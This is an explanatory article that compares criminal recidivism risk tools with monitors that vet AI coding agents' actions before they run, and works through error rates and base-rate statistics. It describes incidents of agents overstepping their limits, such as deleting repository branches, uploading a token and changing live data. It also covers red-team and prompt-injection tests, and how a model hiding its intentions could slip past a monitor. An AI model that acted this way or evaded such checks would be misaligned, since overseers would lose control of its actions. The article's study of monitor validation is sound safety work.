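# Lessons from criminal risk assessment for monitors that flag AI agent actions before execution

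## What are recidivism tools and pre-execution monitors?

Recidivism is a return to crime by someone with a prior arrest or conviction. Courts, prisons and parole boards have tried to predict it for decades, and many use statistical risk tools that score a person's chance of reoffending or missing a court date. Judges consult these scores when deciding whether to hold a defendant in jail before trial. Similar tools inform sentencing, probation and parole, according to Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice*.

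AI agents pose a similar but newer problem. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as by running commands, sending messages or editing files, and some of its actions can do irreversible damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A monitor is a separate system that judges an agent's proposed action before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person.

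In both settings, a flag is a verdict that a case is dangerous or high-risk. Researchers who study risk tools and those who build monitors rarely cite each other, so most comparisons of the two systems are inferences that have to start from how each one works.

### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is an American risk tool used between arrest and the end of a criminal case. It is simple enough to work through by hand. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an organisation that helps courts use the PSA, explains the method in *How the PSA Works*.

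The PSA has nine factors:

- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent (with an extra item for people aged 20 or younger)
- whether another charge was pending at the time of the arrest
- a prior misdemeanour conviction
- a prior felony conviction
- a prior violent conviction
- a missed court hearing in the past two years
- a missed hearing longer ago than that
- a prior sentence to incarceration

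According to APPR, staff in most places look these facts up in local databases. The list includes nothing about work, housing, family or drug use.

Each factor carries points, with more points for an outcome if the factor was more strongly related to it in the past. Four factors feed the score for failure to appear, which means missing a hearing and having the court respond with a warrant or something similar. Seven feed the score for new criminal arrest, which covers any arrest during release, including one by citation or summons. Software converts each of these two totals to a scale from 1 to 6, where 1 is the lowest risk. Five factors feed a third total, for new violent arrest, which determines only whether the person gets a "violence flag". A pending charge counts toward all three totals. The outcomes are based on what police and courts did, so they include arrests that lead to no conviction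 and omit crimes that nobody reports.

To know what a score of 4 means, someone has to look at what happened to earlier people who scored 4. Slides by Bersch (2016) give such figures from the tool's research and development. The share of people who missed court was 10, 15, 20, 31, 35 and 40%, from the lowest failure-to-appear score to the highest, so most people came to court even at the highest score. For new criminal activity, the six rates were 10, 15, 23, 30, 48 and 55%.

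APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids local officials from changing the factors, points or scales, and tells users to report the three results separately. Officials do choose how the results affect release. Before a jurisdiction starts using the PSA, it must write a Release Conditions Matrix, a table that matches scores to conditions of release. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* combines the two six-point scores in a grid to reach one of five risk levels, and a violence flag moves the defendant up a level. Local policy can therefore combine results after scoring, even though APPR requires them to be reported separately, and two people with identical scores in different counties may face different recommendations.

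The judge then decides. Brookings notes that judges can disregard a recommendation that seems too strict or too lax. Departing from the score's recommendation is called an override. Brookings also notes that these tools estimate only the risk of releasing someone without support. A defendant with a poor forecast might reliably appear in court after a text-message reminder, but the score doesn't reflect that.

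Other risk tools differ in their evidence and purpose. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) has 54 items, which staff score from an interview and case files. The items cover employment, family and substance use as well as criminal history. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product whose maker withheld details of its formula. In 2016, Eric Loomis unsuccessfully challenged that secrecy in the Wisconsin Supreme Court after a judge had used his COMPAS score at sentencing. Static-99 applies to adult men with a sexual offence on record and uses ten items, most of them facts about the past that treatment cannot change.

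### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its manual setting, it asks the user's permission before most commands and file edits. Users approve 97% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) interprets this as a sign that many people click by reflex. In auto mode, a second model decides instead of the user. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most subscribers in August 2026, and its current documentation describes it as the normal starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

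An action can pass through up to three tiers, but most actions never reach the monitor, which is the third. The first tier lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, as well as any commands the user has put on a standing list. Auto mode suspends the broadest entries on that list, such as a rule permitting every command that begins with "python", because a Python script can do most of what any other program can. The second tier lets through edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review afterwards. Everything else goes to the monitor, which Anthropic calls the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, file operations beyond the project folder, and the launch of subagents (helpers that do work for the main agent).

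In the design Anthropic first published, the monitor works in two stages. The first stage produces a single token, roughly one word, meaning yes or no to blocking, and it is instructed to lean toward blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the monitor reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Because the second stage reviews only flagged actions, it can clear a false alarm but cannot catch anything the first stage missed. Anthropic acknowledges that the second stage also releases a few dangerous actions that the first had stopped.

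The monitor checks an action against a list of block rules, such as those against mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs and running code from untrusted sources. It then applies a short list of exceptions and finally compares the action with what the user asked for. The last step matters most for agents that overreach while trying to help. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch deletion, even if the agent judges it helpful. Users cannot authorise a few categories of action at all. Anthropic has since made sending code or secrets to outside destinations a "hard deny", so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

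The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning the exact commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor with a claim such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". Anthropic also removes the tools' output to guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or a file for the agent to find. Without that output, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

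Anthropic tried other selections before choosing this one. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the monitor worse on a test set of overeager actions. When the monitor saw only tool calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things that users had clearly requested. Later versions give the monitor extra context, including the user's file of standing instructions, the state of any unsaved work before a command that might erase it, and whether a code upload will go somewhere public.

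After a block, the session continues. The agent receives the reason, which in most sessions is now just the name of the rule, and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and user prompts resume. If no user was present, the original design ended the run at that point, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now continues without the blocked action. Users can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one, which lets the agent retry it.

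### Auto-review in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. By default, it can read files almost anywhere, but it can write only in the folder where the user is running it and cannot use the internet. Actions within those limits run without review, while any action that would cross them needs permission. Since April 2026, users have been able to have a second Codex agent answer these permission requests for them.

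The monitor described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* receives more information than Anthropic's does. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It can therefore often trace where a job number came from. The same access means that text an attacker has planted in a tool's output can also reach the monitor, at least in principle.

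*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The monitor did not review the 9,280 actions that stayed within the sandbox. It reviewed the other 720, which needed permission, and approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer path after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The denials were about 1% of reviewed actions, or 0.07% of all actions, and both percentages would change with a tighter or looser sandbox.

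When the monitor denies an action, it sends the agent its reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, abort the agent's current turn. The user can override a denial, but only for one retry of the exact action, which the monitor reviews and can refuse again. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model that strategically hid its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions don't require a request.

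### Measuring a flag

The snapshot contains verdicts but not whether they were right. To grade a monitor or a risk tool, an evaluator needs both the verdict and the truth for each case. Counting the cases with each combination of verdict and truth produces a table called a confusion matrix. Here is one with invented counts for 1,000 cases.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
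| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the harm occurs or would occur, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, here 90 of 900, also 10%. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful cases that the system fails to flag, here 20 of 100, or 20%. AI papers often report recall instead, which is the share of harmful cases that the system flags, here 80%.

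Precision, which criminologists call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. In the table it is 80 of 170, or 47%. It is easy to confuse with the false positive rate because both involve the 90 false alarms. Those 90 are a tenth of the harmless cases but more than half of the flagged ones, so a reader who sees only "10% false positives" needs to know which total the writer divided by.

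If a system produces a graded score, someone must also choose a threshold, the score above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold misses fewer harmful cases but raises more false alarms. Two further measures describe the scores themselves and do not depend on the threshold.

The first is AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two harmful cases score 5 and 3, and three harmless cases score 4, 2 and 1. Of the six possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless case, the harmful case scores higher in all except 3 against 4, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

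The second is calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. If a tool is calibrated, harm follows in about 20% of the cases it scores at 20%. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a tool can have a high AUC and still misstate the probabilities. If harm followed in 40% of the cases scored at 20%, and in 60% of those scored at 30%, the ranking would be unchanged, but a judge who read the scores as probabilities would underestimate the danger by half. The PSA's 1 to 6 scores are not percentages, and only records of past outcomes, like those in Bersch's slides, can link them to predicted rates. Auto mode and Auto-review return only a verdict, and their makers report error rates and approval rates instead of AUC and calibration.

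### The two side by side

The volumes are hard to compare directly. *Public safety assessment* (2020), in *Criminology & Public Policy*, examined a statewide Kentucky data set of 164,597. Anthropic estimates that developers had to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day under permission prompts, which auto mode replaces. At a hundred decisions each, fewer than 1,700 developers would match the Kentucky total in one day.

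| | PSA | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it judges | A person | A proposed act | A proposed act that would cross the sandbox boundary |
| Question | Will this person miss court, or will police arrest them again? | Is the act dangerous, and did the user authorise it? | Could the act do serious or lasting harm, and did the user ask for it? |
| Time covered | Release until the case ends | The act about to run | The act about to run |
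| Evidence | Nine facts, mostly from official records | User's messages and tool calls, without the agent's prose or tool results | Messages, tool calls and tool outputs, without hidden reasoning |
| Volume | 164,597 in one statewide data set | Stands in for dozens or hundreds of prompts per developer per day | 720 reviews per 10,000 actions in one snapshot |
| After a flag | A judge weighs it and may depart from the recommendation | The act does not run; the agent tries another way; prompts return after repeated blocks | The act does not run; the agent tries another way or asks; repeated denials abort the turn |

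The last row shows what may be the largest difference. A high PSA score is advice to a judge, who has other information and makes the final decision. A monitor's flag takes effect automatically, and a person gets involved only afterwards, if at all. The consequences of a mistake also differ. By Anthropic's account, an agent that is mistakenly blocked usually just has to retry once, whereas a defendant whom a judge wrongly treats as high-risk may wait for trial in jail.

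Outsiders can inspect all three systems to some degree. Anyone with the PSA's published points and a person's record can calculate the same score as the court. OpenAI publishes its default review policy, and a command in Claude Code prints Anthropic's default rules. But a model has to interpret these instructions, which are written in ordinary language, so reading them in full is not enough to be sure of the verdict on a particular command.

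How often do these systems err, and who measured this? If only a few actions in 10,000 would do real harm, what fraction of a monitor's flags can be correct? Do a tool's scores and a monitor's flags mean the same thing in a new setting? The PSA uses the same points when a new county adopts it, and a monitor may have to judge a new company's systems or a newer agent than the one its makers tested it on. It is also unclear how a judge or an engineer could check whether a flag was right after acting on it. A judge who jails a defendant does not find out whether that person would have come to court, and an engineer whose monitor blocks a command does not see what the command would have done.

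Other questions concern how people and agents respond to the verdicts. An agent that learns why the monitor refused its action will try something else, and the conditions a court imposes change a defendant's life. How much do the scores alter the behaviour they are meant to describe? Do judges follow risk scores, and do they decide better with them? Would a developer who had to approve each command notice the dangerous one? If the courts' experience answers some of these questions, which answers also hold for code that is about to run?

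## How accurate are these tools, and how good is the evidence?

Criminal risk assessment tools rank people by risk somewhat better than chance. Monitors appear to do considerably better, but most of their published error rates come from the companies that make the monitors, and the dangerous actions in those tests are either few or artificial.

### Risk tools at sentencing

*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence on 11 widely used tools, including COMPAS, the LSI-R and Static-99. It includes only validation studies, which test a finished tool on new people, because tools tend to look more accurate on the data used to build them. The review found 36 such studies, covering 597,665 people in seven countries. Researchers followed these people for periods ranging from six months to more than ten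 years, usually checking for a new arrest, charge or conviction.

In 27 of the studies, which we call independent, none of the tool's developers was an author. These covered 177,711 people, about 30% of the total, and the other nine studies covered the rest. For two of the 11 tools, the only validations came from the developers, and for another two the review found no eligible validation.

The main analysis kept the 16 independent studies with more than 500 people. Their AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The pooled AUC was 0.64 for the LSI-R, from six studies, and 0.66 for Static-99, from four. The Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which American federal probation officers use, had the highest pooled AUC, 0.73, but from only two studies. Fazel and colleagues thought the evidence was too limited to rank the tools.

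Smaller studies and studies co-written by a tool's developers typically reported higher AUCs. The highest AUC for Static-99 came from a study that was both. Chance should lower the AUCs of small studies as often as it raises them, so this pattern suggests some selection in which studies researchers ran or published. However, a statistical test across all the tools found no clear sign of publication bias.

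Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for Static-99, and most gave no false positive or false negative rates. A judge could learn from the studies that people with high scores reoffend more often than people with low scores, but usually not what share of people labeled "high risk" reoffend, or how many people who don't reoffend get that label.

The reviewers assessed the studies with PROBAST (Prediction model Risk Of Bias ASsessment Tool), a checklist from medicine that covers the people studied, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Fourteen of the 16 large independent studies had a high risk of bias. In ten of the 16, all American, researchers could usually search only one state's records, so they could count someone who moved away and committed a crime elsewhere as not having reoffended. Eight had problems in their analysis, such as leaving participants out, ignoring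 differences in follow-up time or having fewer than 100 reoffenders. A high risk of bias means that a study could have misjudged a tool's performance, not that the tool performs badly. Fazel and colleagues add that a checklist designed for medicine may be too strict for research on crime.

An AUC of 0.64 may still be better than courts would achieve without the tools. The review cites earlier research in which they typically predicted better than people using unstructured judgement.

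Later work has not changed these conclusions much. *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage* (Ryland, Burghart and colleagues, 2025) found that some newer tools built on large data sets performed better, but that the evidence did not support routine use of most existing ones. The evidence is even more limited for rarer crimes. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* found many case studies and very small samples, nearly all compiled from public sources, and could not recommend any tool over another.

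OxRec, a newer tool for predicting violent reoffending after prison, has had fuller tests. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues tested it on 1,770 people in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* and found an AUC of 0.71. They also fixed a threshold in advance, at a predicted two-year risk of 40%. At that threshold, the tool flagged 77% of those who went on to reoffend violently and 46% of those who didn't. These rates are much more useful than an AUC alone because they show how the tool would perform if a court acted on the score. But Fazel helped to develop OxRec and co-wrote this study, so it isn't independent by the standard of his own review. He also co-wrote a further English test, *External validation of a risk assessment tool (OxRec) of violent reoffending* (Dickson, Short and colleagues, 2026).

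### What the makers of monitors report

Anthropic published three error rates, each measured on a different set of actions, with its first description of auto mode, when the monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The false positive rate came from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The fast first stage would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%.

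To measure misses, Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The full monitor missed 17% of them, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. The sample excludes any overreach that nobody noticed. If those cases are subtler than the ones people caught, the true miss rate is higher.

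The third set held 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out of the user's environment, many of them disguised. The monitor missed 5.7%.

Seventeen per cent of 52 is only about nine missed actions, so the rate is imprecise. The standard error is √(0.173 × 0.827 / 52), or 5.2 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of 7% to 28%. The Wilson formula, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 9% to 30%. Auto mode's real miss rate on actions like these might therefore be anywhere from one in eleven to nearly one in three. (The first stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 actions, which suggests that Anthropic averaged over repeated runs.) The same formula gives 4% to 7% for the synthetic set. That range is narrower, but it applies only to artificial attempts of this kind.

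In August 2026, Anthropic added a larger test as part of a study of how well people review permission prompts. It replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, and auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, a miss rate of 11%. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the commands were distinct. If a few recurred many times, the test provides less evidence than 1,053 distinct commands would.

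OpenAI's figures for Auto-review are harder to assess because Trębacz and colleagues published percentages without the number of cases. The monitor denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The researchers report in a footnote that the prompt injection figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. They say the monitor mostly allowed those cases because they weren't serious enough, often in line with their own judgement. That may be reasonable, but the denial rate then depends on which attacks are counted.

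Auto-review scored 96.1% on the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench. This score counts a rejection anywhere in a sequence of actions as a success, so a monitor could get credit for rejecting a harmless step and then letting the harmful one pass.

Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved themselves. This shows that it rarely interferes with requests users accept, but it doesn't show how often its decisions are wrong. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) also distinguishes between approval rates and error rates for another monitor.

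### Tests by outsiders

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode for two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more context. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the strengthened monitor caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

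The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but those figures combine the unseen attacks with attacks Anthropic had used to improve the monitor. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the reported changes mean the new version would miss about 8% of them (half of the 12% the old version missed, plus 2% of the 88% it caught). Most of the gain therefore seems to have carried over to new attacks. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

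Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the same campaign without giving error rates. It focuses on questions that a percentage can hide, such as whether a monitor should object when an agent writes a risky change or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. If the monitor waits, a tester who expected it to object early will record a miss, while a tester who thinks it should wait will record a correct decision.

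Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both companies' products against prompt injection. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

This striking difference reflects more than the monitors' performance. Without a monitor, only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded on average, so auto mode had almost none left to stop. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 19.03% without a monitor and more than two thirds lower with Auto-review. Testers had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. In addition, ten runs of the same scenario aren't ten independent attacks. If the 72 scenarios are treated as the sample instead, a result of zero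 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

| Monitor and test | Dangerous cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Auto mode, synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, planted commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Auto mode, Apollo attacks after changes | Not stated | 7% |
| Auto-review, synthetic overeager actions | Not stated | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, synthetic injections, three categories | Not stated | 0.7% |
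| Auto-review, synthetic injections, all categories | Not stated | 9.8% |
| Auto-review, MonitoringBench (hard) | Not stated | 3.9% |

### Seeing the act and forecasting it

None of these figures is an AUC, so they can't be compared directly with the risk tools' 0.57 to 0.75. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that shows a language model the user's request and the agent's actions and asks whether the latest action serves a goal the user never set. AlignmentCheck reached an AUC of 0.93 on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, and 0.82 or 0.86 on a synthetic benchmark called AgentDrift, depending on the underlying model. All three AUCs are well above the risk tools' range, but they come from scoring whole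 sessions after the fact, and Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, which may have inflated the first result.

The most likely reason is that a monitor can usually check the harmful act itself, such as a command to delete a database, whereas a risk tool has to forecast what a person will do over months or years from a few facts about the past. Much of what decides the outcome, such as whether the person finds work or whether the police make an arrest, hasn't happened yet, so no tool could find it in a case file.

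Auto mode's mistakes fit this explanation. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected a dangerous action, such as deleting files or overwriting a project's history, but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. It had access to the command but had to infer what the user would have accepted. The monitor also did better on synthetic attempts at data theft, which no user had asked for, than on overeager actions, where it was harder to tell whether the user had given permission.

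Monitors can still misclassify actions that are visible to them. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a research monitor that checks each tool call before it runs, and analyses all 575 errors the monitor made on a group of benchmarks. Of the 268 misses, 47 involved misinterpreting what a tool did or failing to detect malicious use of it. In 79 of the 307 false alarms, the agent had encountered something suspicious and handled it safely.

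A monitor's job should be harder if it can't see the act itself, and *PreAct-Bench* (2026) comes close to testing this. It has 1,000 short sequences of actions from academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. The monitor is shown only the steps before the first openly unethical one and must predict whether the sequence will end in wrongdoing. In one sequence, someone handling university admissions publishes the criteria, adjusts the weights in the scoring rubric and discusses how applicants fit with the faculty. Each step is defensible, but together they prepare the way for favouring candidates with ties to particular professors.

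GPT-5-mini wrote the sequences in pairs, with one honest and one dishonest version for each task. The researchers then removed wording that gave away the dishonest ones, such as "frame as", and rejected any rewrite that changed more than a quarter of the words.

The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). Since half the sequences are dishonest, a monitor that flagged every sequence would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. A useful monitor has to score higher than 0.667, and several did not.

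| Who judged | F1 on PreAct-Bench |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
| GPT-5-mini (wrote the sequences) | 0.852 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Flagging everything | 0.667 |
| GPT-4o | 0.613 |
| Qwen3Guard, three sizes | 0.175 to 0.261 |

The human score comes from 40 sampled sequences in each of the five fields. It excludes annotators who scored below 0.3, which raises the score. Agreement between annotators averaged 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

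Models with similar F1 scores can also make different errors. GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the dishonest sequences but raised almost no false alarms, while Gemma missed 14% and raised many more false alarms. Qwen3Guard, a family of models built to detect unsafe content, did worst, probably because it had learned to detect overt harm.

The same models did better when more of the wrongdoing was visible. GPT-5.4 scored 0.970 on a set of transcripts in which a trading agent may have used inside information, 0.844 on DecomposedHarm, which splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps, and 0.815 on PreAct-Bench. Qwen3-8B scored 0.936, 0.864 and 0.727 on the same three tests. Within PreAct-Bench, scores also rose as monitors saw more of the steps leading up to the act.

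This supports the explanation, though not conclusively. The three benchmarks differ in subject and writing as well as in what they hide, and newer models may do better on all of them. Predicting outcomes in PreAct-Bench is also much easier than predicting recidivism. Its sequences have five to ten steps, and the dishonest ones follow a plan from the start, while many people who reoffend had no plan to do so when they were scored.

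Turning on step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of nearly all the Qwen3 models, by as much as 0.21. The models tended to evaluate each step in isolation or accept anything that followed a formal procedure. Auto mode also misses more after its reasoning stage, though perhaps only because the first stage errs toward blocking. Both findings are reasons to test whether reasoning helps a monitor rather than assume it does.

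### What the test cases are made of

Criminologists can usually take their cases from court records, but people who test monitors often have to write their own. Those invented cases can be easy or hard in ways that real ones aren't.

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked or abnormal agents. These detectors mostly score finished sessions, but the problems the audit found are also relevant to monitors that act before execution. In test sets with both harmful and harmless cases, between 16.5% and 86.3% were attacks or anomalies. None of the evaluations varied that share, although the precision of a flag depends on it and real attacks are probably much rarer. Only four reported a measure that didn't depend on a single threshold. Six included no test on a second benchmark or other outside source, and only one tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

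A detector can also score well for the wrong reason. In the AgentDojo benchmark, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones. A rule that only looked for those phrases had an AUC of 0.998, easily beating AlignmentCheck, but it would not catch an attacker who used other words.

A detector's false positive rate also depends on which harmless cases it is tested on. One simple detector in the same study flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of the harmless AgentDrift sessions that were designed to be difficult. Auto mode's 0.4% comes from the daily work of Anthropic's employees, and a team whose legitimate work involves deleting servers or moving credentials might see a higher rate.

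Small tests by developers are common. For example, *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a recall of 0.688 for a guard, based on 29 cases that the researchers wrote themselves, many to get past the guard's published list of patterns. They warn that the result shows how the guard fails, not how often it would fail on real traffic. Most figures from synthetic attacks have the same limitation.

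Even a large and realistic test can be misleading if it reports only an AUC. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studied monitors that read an agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works. The agent had just read a malicious instruction, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would obey it in any of ten attempts. One monitor had an AUC of 0.92, but when Gao set its threshold to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe. An AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose. If a few harmless cases have the highest scores, a strict threshold can be higher than the score of every dangerous case.

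Gao also calculates the minimum number of harmless cases needed to set a threshold. Suppose an operator sets it at the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases. If more than 5% of all harmless cases score above that threshold, the chance that none of the *m* did is less than 0.95^*m*, which falls below 5% only when *m* is at least 59. On another benchmark, Gao had 23 such cases, too few to set a threshold even for a 10% false alarm rate, and so reported no working alarm. The cases must be independent, so ten runs of one task count as one case.

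A monitor's error rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per session. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a session with 100 harmless actions has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996^100 = 0.33). Error rates for risk tools are less ambiguous because a study normally counts each person once.

### What a proper validation would require

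None of these monitor evaluations uses PROBAST, so applying it to them is an inference. Its four parts translate fairly directly.

| Part of PROBAST | What it would ask of a monitor test |
|---|---|
| Participants | Do the actions come from real use, including harmless ones that look dangerous? |
| Predictors | Does the monitor see only what it would see at the moment of decision? |
| Outcome | Did someone decide which actions were harmful without relying on the monitor's verdict? |
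| Analysis | Are there enough independent harmful cases, with none left out and an interval around each rate? |

The hardest part of testing a monitor is establishing the outcome. Court records may miss crimes, but they record new convictions independently of the risk assessment tool. Deciding whether an agent's action was harmful often means judging what the user wanted and what might have happened, and evaluators increasingly ask other models to make that judgement. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated the severity of failures in 2,904 coding sessions after the fact, on a scale of 1 to 10. The reference ratings came from a more elaborate process that also used models. The best single model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference, but those of two Claude models had a correlation of 0.93 with each other.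 Models with the same blind spots could agree on a wrong answer. The researchers reviewed a sample by hand and agreed with the reference in 99 of 100 cases, which is reassuring, although they acknowledge that the method is circular.

The models also used the severity scale differently from one another. In one session, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production process and changed live data. The reference severity was 8, but the models' ratings ranged from 2 to 7. A rule that sent everything above 6 to a human reviewer would therefore have caught the incident with some models and missed it with others. This study did measure the gap between the ratings and a reference, which 34 of the 36 studies in Fazel's review did not do for risk tools.

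Sample size is a more practical obstacle. Fazel and colleagues cite a guideline of at least 100 outcome events for a validation, which means about 500 people if a fifth of them reoffend. Auto mode's 52 real cases are about half the recommended 100. Even with 100 cases, a 17% miss rate would have a confidence interval of 11% to 26%. If one agent action in 10,000 were harmful, a random sample would need a million actions to include 100 harmful ones, and someone would have to find and label those 100.

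This is why developers plant dangerous actions, which is fine as long as they keep those results separate from results on real traffic. A random sample of real traffic can show how often a monitor blocks harmless work, and planted cases can show which kinds of harm it misses. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting precision at several assumed attack rates, giving the false positive rate for each kind of harmless case, and setting the threshold before looking at the test data. They also recommend testing a simple text-matching rule alongside the detector, which would reveal the flaw in a benchmark like the one with five telltale phrases.

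Independent testing may be harder to arrange than good statistics. Government agencies have paid for most validations of risk tools, and Fazel and colleagues note that many agencies hire the tool's own developers to do them. Fazel and colleagues want research charities and other outside funders to pay instead. Outsiders have begun to test monitors, but in the Apollo and Trajectory Labs tests the maker of auto mode was either a partner or the client. Monitors also change much faster than risk tools. The LSI-R dates from 1995, and a ten-year-old study of it still covers the same items, whereas a new model or new instructions can make a monitor's error rates out of date within weeks. Apollo Research expects to repeat its campaigns periodically, including when a new monitor version is released.

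## What does a flag mean when harm is rare?

Auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. The chance that a flag is right also depends on the base rate, which is how common dangerous commands are. If they are rare enough, most blocks are mistakes even with error rates this low, so a developer who sees a command blocked can't assume that it was almost certainly dangerous.

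### From error rates to precision

Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Of N actions, πN are harmful, and the monitor flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and the monitor flags f(1 − π)N of those. Precision is the harmful share of all the flags, and N cancels out:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, which here is a flag. The table applies it to a million actions, using auto mode's two published rates and three assumed base rates.

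| Assumed base rate | Harmful | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |

The number of correct catches falls a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, but the number of false alarms barely changes because nearly all the actions in every row are harmless.

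The same calculation is quicker with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by r/f, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. For auto mode, r/f is 0.83/0.004, or about 208. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds are 1 to 999 before the flag and 208 to 999 after it, or a probability of about 17%.

Auto mode's second stage raises a flag's likelihood ratio about 19-fold, but it also causes the monitor to miss more overeager actions. The first stage alone catches 93.4% of overeager actions and blocks 8.5% of harmless ones, so its flag multiplies the odds that an action is overeager by only 11. If 1 in 1,000 actions were overeager, about 1% of the first stage's flags would be correct.

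The wide interval around auto mode's miss rate affects precision far less than the base rate does. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, precision is between 15% and 19% for any true miss rate from 9% to 30%.

### How rare is a harmful action?

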